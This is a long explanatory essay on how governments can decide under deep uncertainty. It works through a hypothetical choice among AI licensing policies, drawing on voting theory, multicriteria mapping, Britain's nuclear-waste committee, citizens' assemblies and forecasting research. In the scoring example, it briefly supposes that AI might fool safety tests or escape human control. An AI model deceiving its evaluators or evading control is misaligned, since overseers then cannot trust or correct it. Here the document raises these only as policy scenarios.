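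| Halt | 90 | 20 | 20 |

Three groups of officials give the criteria different weights. For the group that cares most about safety, the Halt's total is 0.7 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 69.

| Group's main concern | Weights (safety/power/benefits) | No rule | Staged rule | Halt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | 70/10/20 | 38 | 61 | 69 |
| Spread of power | 20/60/20 | 58 | 56 | 34 |
| Benefits | 20/20/60 | 70 | 64 | 34 |
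| **Average of the groups** | | **55** | **60** | **46** |

The three groups accept the same nine scores but still disagree. The Staged rule does best on average, although every group ranks it second.

A vote would choose No rule instead, because two of the three groups prefer it to both the Staged rule and the Halt. The Staged rule has the higher average because averaging takes account of how strongly each group feels. The safety group puts the Staged rule 23 points ahead of No rule, while the other two put it only 2 and 6 points behind.

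Averaging the groups' scores assumes that a point means the same to every group, which nobody can check, and it rewards a group that exaggerates. A simple average also gives the groups equal weight, but the Staged rule still has the highest average if the safety group has between about 15% and 76% of the weight and the other two groups split the rest evenly.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The officials might hope to find a voting rule that avoids these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a famous theorem in 1951 about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. In its standard form, it covers any finite group of at least two people ranking at least three options, and sets four conditions:

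- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always puts the options in a consistent order.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first. Suppose one official ranks the policies, from best to worst, No rule, Staged rule, Halt, and another ranks them Staged rule, Halt, No rule. A third, who thinks half-measures create false confidence, ranks the policies Halt, No rule, Staged rule. Two of the three prefer No rule to the Staged rule, two prefer the Staged rule to the Halt, and two prefer the Halt to No rule. Every policy loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide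 the winner.

Stirling probably has results like Arrow's theorem in mind when he writes that, under ambiguity, scientific analysis is not guaranteed to lead to a single policy answer. He is right about that, but he also calls definitive science-based decisions "a fundamental contradiction in terms", which Arrow's theorem doesn't support. The theorem shows that no rule works for every combination of rankings, but a rule can still work for many of them.

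The licensing example is one of the easy cases. If the policies are lined up from loosest to strictest, each group likes a policy less the further it is from the group's favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent result when an odd number of voters have preferences like this. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, so it doesn't rule out averaging the groups' scores. Averaging takes into account how strongly people feel, but it assumes that the groups' points are comparable. The officials can therefore reach a decision, but they have to defend the procedure as well as the result.

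### Mapping views without merging them

Multicriteria mapping, which Stirling developed in the late 1990s, puts off that choice of procedure. A researcher interviews each participant separately for two or three hours. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, divide the work into five steps:

1. **Options.** Researchers define a core set that everyone assesses, and participants can add their own.
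2. **Criteria.** Participants choose and define whatever matters to them. They can also reject an option on principle, for example if they think no benefit could make up for a risk of human extinction.
3. **Scores.** Participants give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion, and explain what would have to be true for each.
4. **Weights.** Participants say how much each criterion matters.
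5. **Review.** Software adds up the weighted scores and shows a range for each option. Participants can go back and change anything until the picture matches their view.

Scoring takes 60 to 90 minutes, and the other steps are each much shorter. The researchers then compare the pictures and the reasons behind them. Coburn and colleagues warn against using the method just to produce a single combined view, and consider the reasons at least as important as the numbers.

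Asking for two scores helps separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Suppose all three groups give the Staged rule a safety score of 30 if AI can fool the tests and 80 if it can't. The safety group's total for the rule ranges from 40 to 75. The top of that range is above the Halt's 69, so research on the tests could change this group's choice. The benefits group's total ranges from 58 to 68, which is always below No rule's 70, so the same research wouldn't change its choice.

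The map can also help people find ways to improve a policy. The group concerned about power puts the Staged rule only two points behind No rule. If government funding for small developers' testing costs raised the Staged rule's score on spread of power from 50 to 54, that group would rank the rule first.

### The crop study

In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, Stirling and Mayer (2001) tested the method on GM oilseed rape, at the height of a bitter public argument over GM food. The consumer goods company Unilever paid for the work. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, the 12 participants came from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations.

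*Guide to Multicriteria Evaluation for Environmental Justice Organisations* (Gerber, Rodríguez-Labajos and colleagues, 2013) describes the design and results. Every participant assessed six ways of growing the crop. Three didn't involve GM: organic farming, conventional intensive farming, and integrated pest management, which aims to reduce pesticide use. The other three allowed GM crops with either separate handling and labelling, monitoring after release, or voluntary limits on where farmers grow them. Participants could add up to six more options, and together they used 117 criteria.

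The GM options clearly came out best for only three participants, all from government or industry. For two others from the same sectors, whether GM came out best depended on conditions, and organic farming sometimes did better. One participant put 100% of the weight on human health, gave every GM option the top score and every other option the bottom score, and expressed no uncertainty. Many of the others expressed so much uncertainty that the optimistic score for their worst option was higher than the pessimistic score for their best.

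Industry and public-interest participants did agree on some points. Both groups ranked voluntary limits no higher than the middle of the GM options, and sometimes last. Conventional intensive farming tended to do badly with everyone. This matters because, as Stirling notes, regulators routinely ask whether a new technology is worse than what people already use. A GM crop could pass that test even if nearly everyone preferred a third option.

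Twelve hand-picked people can show what kinds of view exist but not how common each one is. It is also hard to find any effect on policy. The minister liked the results, but Stirling and Mayer claimed only "modest insights for policymaking". Stirling later sat on the government's 2003 scientific review of GM crops, which set out gaps in knowledge and differing views instead of forcing a consensus. He thinks this helped supporters and critics work together, but hostility continued, and the minutes record covert attempts to damage his career. By 2010, no government had repeated the experiment.

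Later studies using the method sometimes found more agreement than people expected. The University of Sussex describes a project on Britain's shortage of kidneys for transplant, in which four panels of 12 citizens used the method over a few weeks alongside a group of experts. Some policies came out clearly ahead despite wide disagreement. In another project, citizens and specialists compared climate engineering with other responses to climate change, and cutting emissions consistently did better.

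### Britain's nuclear waste

A government eventually has to choose, and Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) shows how deliberation can lead to a recommendation. By 2003, British governments had spent almost 30 years failing to find a permanent site for their most dangerous nuclear waste. The waste already in store or certain to arise would fill London's Royal Albert Hall five times. Local protests had stopped a drilling programme, and the government had rejected a planned underground laboratory at Sellafield in 1997.

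The government let the committee start again with every option open. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes the next two and a half years of work. The members consulted the public and interested groups in four rounds, using citizens' panels, open meetings and a project with 1,305 school students. They also drew up a shortlist of options. Expert panels scored these on a set of criteria, and the members separately weighed the science, the ethics and the public's views as a whole, without a formula.

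The committee recommended burying the waste deep underground, storing it safely until a site was ready, and building only where the local community was willing. In October 2006 the government accepted the recommendation for burial and interim storage (IEMA, 2006).

Some scientists thought the committee gave too little weight to expert knowledge. Two scientific members left in 2005, one dismissed and the other in protest. While the committee was still working, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, urged it to engage more effectively with scientists. In *CoRWM* (2006), the academy nevertheless welcomed burial as the best approach but asked for a more detailed scientific justification. So the wide consultation had not led the committee to an answer the academy thought technically wrong.

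Twenty years later, Britain still has no site. The first search ended in 2013, when Cumbria's county council pulled out. Four areas later formed partnerships to consider hosting the waste. BEC Business Cluster's *The Future of Radioactive Waste Disposal in the UK* reports that the search now involves two, both in Cumbria. The South Copeland GDF Community Partnership (2026), one of the two, was still holding public meetings in May 2026. Residents will have to approve any site in a test of public support, and a decision could take 10 to 15 years.

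CoRWM settled how to dispose of the waste, which was easier than settling where. The waste came from past and existing activities, so opponents of nuclear power could accept burial without approving new reactors. An AI committee would lack this advantage, because officials can't separate a licensing rule for AI from the question of whether companies should build more capable models.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

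In citizens' assemblies, ordinary people do some of this deliberation. Organisers invite a large random sample and choose members by lottery from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, and discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, who keep a few people from dominating. They then vote on recommendations.

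A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin designed, starts in a similar way but produces an estimate of what the public would think if it had time to learn about the subject. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then ask the same survey questions again. The participants don't have to agree on anything.

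France held one of the best-known climate assemblies in 2019 and 2020. The government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Over about nine months they produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that these would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He then rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends.

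Parliament passed a climate law in 2021 that included many of the remaining proposals, often in a weaker form. A plan to add climate protection to the constitution failed because the two houses couldn't agree on the wording. The assembly's members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals. The assembly did affect French law, but Macron's promise had led its members to expect much more.

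### Public deliberation about AI

Assemblies on AI have been smaller or narrower. In early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to advise on the EU's approach to AI. The same year, Stanford University researchers published the results of a deliberative poll for Meta, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Neither was designed to find out how much risk of catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits.

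*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study from March 2026, does cover catastrophe, but its setting was a public talk. 89 people at Harvard answered the same questions before and after an event with Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. A moderator then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions.

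The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most people, 61%, didn't change their answer. The others mostly became more worried, and how much they already knew made a large difference:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
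| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have caused the difference between them.

The audience chose to come, and before the talk 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote it. The results therefore don't show what a representative assembly would conclude, but they suggest that an hour with one persuasive speaker can change newcomers' views substantially. Most members of an assembly on AI would be newcomers, so its organisers would have to choose the speakers very carefully.

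### Who defines existential risk

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, made the best-known case for including more people in this debate in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They start with how the field defines existential catastrophe. Many researchers follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as anything that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Applying this definition requires a view of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has mostly relied on one "techno-utopian" view, in which humanity should use advanced technology to create as much value as possible over the very long term.

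The choice of definition matters for the licensing decision. On Bostrom's definition, a permanent Halt could be an existential catastrophe, because it might stop technological progress forever even if nobody died. Many people would find that bizarre, and surveying people only about the probability of "existential catastrophe" would hide the disagreement.

Cremer and Kemp point out that the people who hold this view are few, influential and unlike most of humanity, although everyone bears the risks they study. Cremer and Kemp also worry that a belief in enormous future stakes could justify extreme measures, such as global surveillance. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures are worth having. They also want the field to consider more moral views, and the public to have a say in how much risk to accept.

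Their criticism applies to some arguments about AI much more than others. Someone who fears that AI will kill the eight billion people alive today doesn't need a theory about the distant future. Wider participation also can't include future generations, who may have the most at stake. But the critics are right that expertise in AI or forecasting gives nobody special authority over how to weigh safety against liberty or medical progress. Those weights can decide the policy, as the three groups in the example show.

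### Objections and replies

Organisers can influence the result by how they divide the criteria. Suppose an assembly gives the three criteria in the licensing example equal weight. The Staged rule wins with 60, ahead of No rule's 57 and the Halt's 43. Now suppose the organisers split "benefits" into "medical benefits" and "economic benefits", with the same scores for each, and weight all four criteria equally. The winner is then No rule, with 65 to the Staged rule's 62.5. The mapping interviews in the crop study also started from equal weights, although participants could then change them.

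Organisers can guard against this by letting opposing groups choose equal numbers of witnesses, publishing all the materials, and allowing members to add options and criteria. Running two assemblies with different briefs would be a stronger test. If they reached the same conclusion, critics would find it harder to blame the framing.

Critics also doubt that lay people can understand the technical questions. That is a good reason not to ask an assembly to estimate the probability that AI will escape human control. CoRWM dealt with this problem by having expert panels score the options and using the public's views to weigh them. This division is imperfect because a safety score already depends on whose safety counts and which harms the experts include. Assembly members should therefore be able to question the scores, and experts should explain what they left out.

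Slow deliberation is a more serious problem for AI than for nuclear waste. The French assembly took nine months and CoRWM two and a half years, and AI could change a great deal in either period. But people's values probably change more slowly than the technology. A government could ask an assembly to weight the criteria now and update only the scores when new models appear, so ministers wouldn't need a new assembly for each decision.

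AI could also speed up the process. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a study in which participants rated discussions with an AI facilitator about as highly as those with a human one. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn plain descriptions of a planning problem into a working computer model, and got acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction, but they tested only two hypothetical problems. Using a company's AI model to summarise a debate about whether to restrict that company would also create a conflict of interest, so an assembly on licensing would need human facilitators or at least human checks.

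Governments can ignore an assembly, as the French members discovered. One remedy is to put the question to all voters. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and 66% of voters approved the necessary constitutional change the following year. For most decisions, though, there is good reason to keep assemblies advisory, because voters can't remove the members if things go wrong. CoRWM took this view of its own work, writing that "representative democracy ultimately decides". A government can still make its choice easier to challenge. Before an assembly on AI licensing meets, ministers could publish which policy each set of weights would favour, and promise to explain to parliament by a fixed date if they choose a different policy from the one the assembly's weights favour.

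## Combining the methods and checking whether they help

Ministers who have to choose an AI licensing policy by Friday don't have time to convene a citizens' assembly. They can still use rough versions of most of the methods if they order them so that each step produces what the next one needs.

### A working order

1. **Sort the dispute.** Each official answers the four questions alone, and then the group compares answers.
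2. **Agree on the outcomes.** The group writes down the event, its threshold and its deadline, lists the policies, and marks any entry on which people's values differ.
3. **Elicit what people can judge.** Experts give probabilities or ranges, and say how strong their evidence is.
4. **Test the options across futures,** looking for the conditions in which each one fails.
5. **Set triggers,** and name the person who must act on each.
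6. **Keep a reserve** of money, staff and legal powers for harms that nobody has listed.

The first two steps are part of what Helgeson calls structuring a decision, as opposed to choosing. Helgeson's example of Boston's water supply shows why officials should settle what counts as failure before they ask for forecasts. In this simplified case, planners want at least a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any year. They work out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would break that standard, and divide all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Scientists then need to estimate only the chance of "too dry". The drawback is that "too dry" covers both mild and severe shortages. The dividing line also applies only to the existing reservoirs, so planners would have to redraw it if they added another.

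The licensing officials can do the same by calculating their thresholds of 1.6% and 14.3% before consulting any experts. Otherwise they may get an answer that is too vague to use. For example, if an expert called AI catastrophe "extremely unlikely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of 0 to 5%, the officials still couldn't choose between No rule and the Staged rule, because that range includes the 1.6% threshold. Lempert and colleagues make the same point in their 2024 study of the IPCC, using the example of a flood manager who would act differently at 1% and at 5%.

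### A week, three months or a standing programme

The schedule below is a suggestion that nobody has tested.

| Step | One week | Three months | Standing programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the dispute | Officials answer the four questions in a morning | Outside critics answer them too | Repeat after a major new model or incident |
| Agree on outcomes | One definition and one loss table | A dozen multicriteria interviews | A citizens' assembly weights the criteria every few years |
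| Elicit | Published estimates and a few calls to experts | A two-round panel with practice questions | A regular panel, with scores for short-term forecasts |
| Test options | A few dozen futures by hand | A small simulation with rival assumptions | Several competing models, updated as evidence arrives |
| Set triggers | One trigger and one review date | Several signposts and a rehearsal | Constant monitoring and outside audits |
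| Keep a reserve | A clause that lets ministers change course quickly | Emergency staff and draft powers | An unspent budget and a record of incidents |

After a week, the officials might recommend the Staged rule with a review in six months. They should also say what happens if ministers miss the review, because that default could last for years.

If time is short, the large simulation model is the first thing to drop. It takes months to build, and the 36 futures in the earlier stress test were enough to find the two main ways the Staged rule fails.

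Officials can often drop a new expert panel next, because its answer may not change their choice. Suppose they put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. They think the Staged rule is equally likely to avert 20%, 60% or 90% of the harm, and would cost 10 if AI is safe. The rule has the lowest average loss, about 52. If they learned the true share from a study before choosing, they would switch to the Halt in the 20% case and cut the loss from 89 to 64. That case has a one in three chance, so the study is worth about 8.

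Now suppose they know that the rule averts 60% of the harm, but think the probability is equally likely to be 5%, 10% or 15%. A panel that found the right probability would change their choice only if it was 15%. The Halt's loss is 2.5 lower in that case, but the case has only a one-in-three chance, so the panel is worth less than 1.

A panel would be worth much more, about 15, if officials gave equal weight to 0.12% and 20% and the panel could show them which was right. But eight weeks of argument in 2023 didn't settle this. Lempert and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that people can reduce with reasonable effort in the time available from uncertainty that they can't. Officials should spend a limited budget on the first kind.

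The one-week version also has to leave out public deliberation. This is a bigger loss, because officials then rely on their own values instead of the public's. They can partly make up for this in an afternoon by showing which policy would rank first under several opposing sets of weights. Defining the event, naming an owner for each trigger and keeping the power to reverse the policy take little time, so officials should do all three even in the shortest version.

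### What experiments have measured

A method could help people understand a decision better, change what they choose, or lead to better results. Researchers have mostly measured the first two.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct comparison of scenarios with forecasts. Participants had to recommend a way to manage a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options, but one group's version presented scenarios and the other's presented forecasts. The groups explored in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

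That is good evidence that the presentation changed people's choices, but whether it improved them depends on how good the forecasts were. In the licensing example, officials with sound reasons to believe a 3% probability would do best with the Staged rule, at an average loss of about 22. If seeing vivid bad futures led them to choose the Halt instead, their average loss would be about 61. The experiment also judged people by robustness, the quality that the developers of these methods recommend.

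Working planners responded similarly in the freight transport study mentioned earlier. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) give its full results in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies. Experts judged real investments before the workshop, studied one scenario in the morning, and compared all the scenarios after lunch.

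In one workshop, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed an agency to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%. There was no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. The 351 recommendations came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent answers.

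Another workshop, at an ocean port, shows how much a single scenario can sway people. By the end of the morning, experts had changed 288 of their 404 judgements about investments (71%). Of these changes, 47% favoured the investment, and the share was 63% for investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario. The organisers assigned the scenarios at random within each type of employer, which makes the result more convincing, but the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful. Experts who had started out certain changed only 37% of their judgements, so scenarios may do least for committed believers and sceptics on AI.

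Most evidence about understanding comes from asking users. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes interviews with experts and two experiments on scenario discovery. The experts found ordinary written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover, but thought computer-derived scenarios held more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs. This supports using stories early in the working order and simulations later.

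The experiments tested a refinement that combines several uncertain inputs into one. If a policy fails whenever the sum of two costs is too high, a box with straight sides fits those failures poorly, but a single "total cost" input fixes that. Users liked the extra accuracy and simplicity mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. In the licensing example, officials could easily follow a measure that added fees to the cost of delays, but one that mixed fees with the probability of catastrophe would confuse them.

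RAND's four workshops with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Californian water wholesaler, were closer to a real decision. RAND presented its RDM analysis at the last one. Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) recorded the methods and their observations in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* to improve later workshops. RAND says the analysis proved very helpful to the agency, but that doesn't show that the agency ended up with more water in a drought.

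None of these studies measured whether the decisions turned out well. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis in which scenario planning was associated with faster growth and higher profits, but they point out that successful companies may simply be more likely to use scenario planning.

A proper test would need many decisions with known results. Suppose one method leads to the better option 50% of the time and another does so 65% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 170 decisions with each method. They will never find 340 comparable governments choosing AI licensing laws, but they could use simulated problems or disguised historical ones.

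### Adoption in climate and water policy

Organisations that advise or plan for governments have steadily taken up these methods. Lempert and colleagues traced their use through six rounds of IPCC reports. In 1990 the IPCC acknowledged that its forecasts were uncertain and expected research to resolve the uncertainty. In the 1995 round, the IPCC's authors tried to compare the costs and benefits of climate action in money and quarrelled, above all over how to value a life in countries with very different incomes. Governments and authors concluded that an objective global calculation wasn't feasible for the time being.

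The IPCC's 2001 reports focused on what to do in the near term, given the uncertainty, rather than on the best course for a century. Guidance for the 2007 reports recommended providing information for robust decisions but didn't explain how to produce it. Adaptation pathways appeared in the 2014 reports. The sixth and latest round added "deep uncertainty" to the glossary and included poorly understood ice-sheet processes in the sea-level projections alongside better-understood ones. The IPCC also began to show when the sea might reach a given height, which the owner of a flood barrier needs to know.

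In the sixth round, the IPCC still used only some of the methods. It assessed more than 1,200 emissions scenarios, then picked a few illustrative ones by expert judgement instead of using a computer to find the groups of scenarios that mattered for policy. For the next round, Lempert and colleagues suggest that the IPCC first outline its final synthesis with policymakers and then decide what science the other reports should cover. At present, information mostly flows from those reports to the synthesis.

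In its sixth round, the IPCC stated with "high confidence" that deep uncertainty methods were enabling timely decisions that avoid foreseeable bad outcomes. But it also found that few places monitor and evaluate adaptation, and that those that do give too little attention to its outcomes. The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on the evidence and the agreement among experts, so this one could rest on many encouraging case studies without measured results. Most of the researchers who traced this history also helped write the sixth-round reports, and Lempert and Marjolijn Haasnoot helped develop the methods. Their study is a good record of which ideas the IPCC used, but it doesn't test whether those ideas led governments to make better decisions.

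Water agencies provide similar evidence. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that the district has stress-tested its long-term plans since 2010 and later paid RAND to test its 2015 plan with RDM. Managers who keep using a method presumably find it worth the money. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* collects more cases, including Denver and the Colorado River. But even basic facts about how these methods are used can be missing. In 2023, a review of the methods for California's Delta still planned to survey how people there used scenarios, according to Maven's Notebook's *Navigating the Unknown*.

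### Do predictions damage trust?

Robert Lempert, one of RDM's developers, argued more broadly in 2025 that the usual tools for bringing expert knowledge into policy rely on predictions, which can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when the world is complex and changing fast. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he concludes that experts should stop asking what will happen and help find policies that work well whatever happens. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) adds that people can manage uncertainty through their choice of action, without waiting for science to remove it.

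The 2024 IPCC study helps explain how the damage could happen. If a policy depends on a forecast, its supporters have a reason to sound surer than they are. Opponents can emphasize the uncertainty to delay action, and the public loses trust if the experts turn out to have overclaimed. A government that justified a Halt by predicting catastrophe within three years would look foolish if none had happened by then, even if the Halt had been a sensible precaution.

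This is plausible, but the experiments above measured choices, confidence and preferences, not trust. Some people may trust an adviser less for refusing to give a number. "Whatever happens" is also too strong, because none of the three licensing policies passed in all 36 futures.

The best argument for probabilities is that they make advisers accountable. *Policy Making in a Post Truth World* (2021) points out that we can judge surgeons and river pilots by their results, while policy advisers get slow, incomplete and ambiguous feedback. Numerical forecasts partly make up for this. We know how badly superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics because they had given a gold-medal performance a 2.3% chance. Scenario writers who had called the same result "plausible" could have claimed to be right whether or not it happened.

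Numbers also let researchers compare methods by giving a panel, a language model and a simple trend rule the same questions and scoring the answers in the same way. There is no equally simple score for a robust plan. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* concludes that forecasting methods have improved so much that it would be irresponsible to ignore them, although users should keep evaluating them. However, nobody who forecasts extinction by 2100 will be scored on that forecast, which limits how far scoring can hold forecasters accountable.

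The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since RDM analysts sometimes use probabilities for the final choice. Popper, Lempert and colleagues suggest in *Forecasts and decisions* (2021) that forecasting and deep uncertainty methods could improve each other. In the licensing example, the stress test showed that the choice depends a lot on how well the Staged rule works. Officials could therefore ask forecasters how likely outside testers are to find a dangerous ability, within six months, in a model that has already passed the official tests. The answer would help officials choose, and they could soon check which forecasts were right.

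### Signs of misuse

Someone who wants a particular policy can use any of these methods to dress it up. An outside reviewer can look for five signs:

| Sign | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| The team chose its range of probabilities after seeing the result | Ask for a dated record of how the team set the range, and recalculate with the original one |
| Every scenario favours the same option | Ask a critic of that option to write a plausible future in which it fails |
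| A trigger has no owner | Ask who must act, with what legal power, by when, and what happens if they don't |
| Organisers fixed the options before a deliberation | Check whether participants could add or reject options, and what happened to their additions |
| Officials cite ignorance only against a policy they dislike | Apply the same argument to the policy they prefer |

Under the worst-case rule, raising the top of the range from 14% to 15% changes the choice from the Staged rule to the Halt. A team that makes this change late in the work should be able to cite new evidence for it.

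Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. One option may be better in every future, and a critic who tries hard to write a counterexample and fails strengthens the case for it. Organisers may fix the options because the law allows only three, in which case they should tell participants about this limit at the start.

Selective appeals to ignorance are harder to spot because each one can be true. An official may argue against a worldwide Halt because nobody knows how it would change politics. Nobody knows how millions of AI agents would change politics either, so the same argument counts against No rule. The official can still prefer No rule, but needs another reason, such as that a Halt would be harder to reverse.

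The reviewer should come from outside the team and see its drafts and messages as well as the final report, which is unlikely to show on its own when the team set the range or who removed an option.
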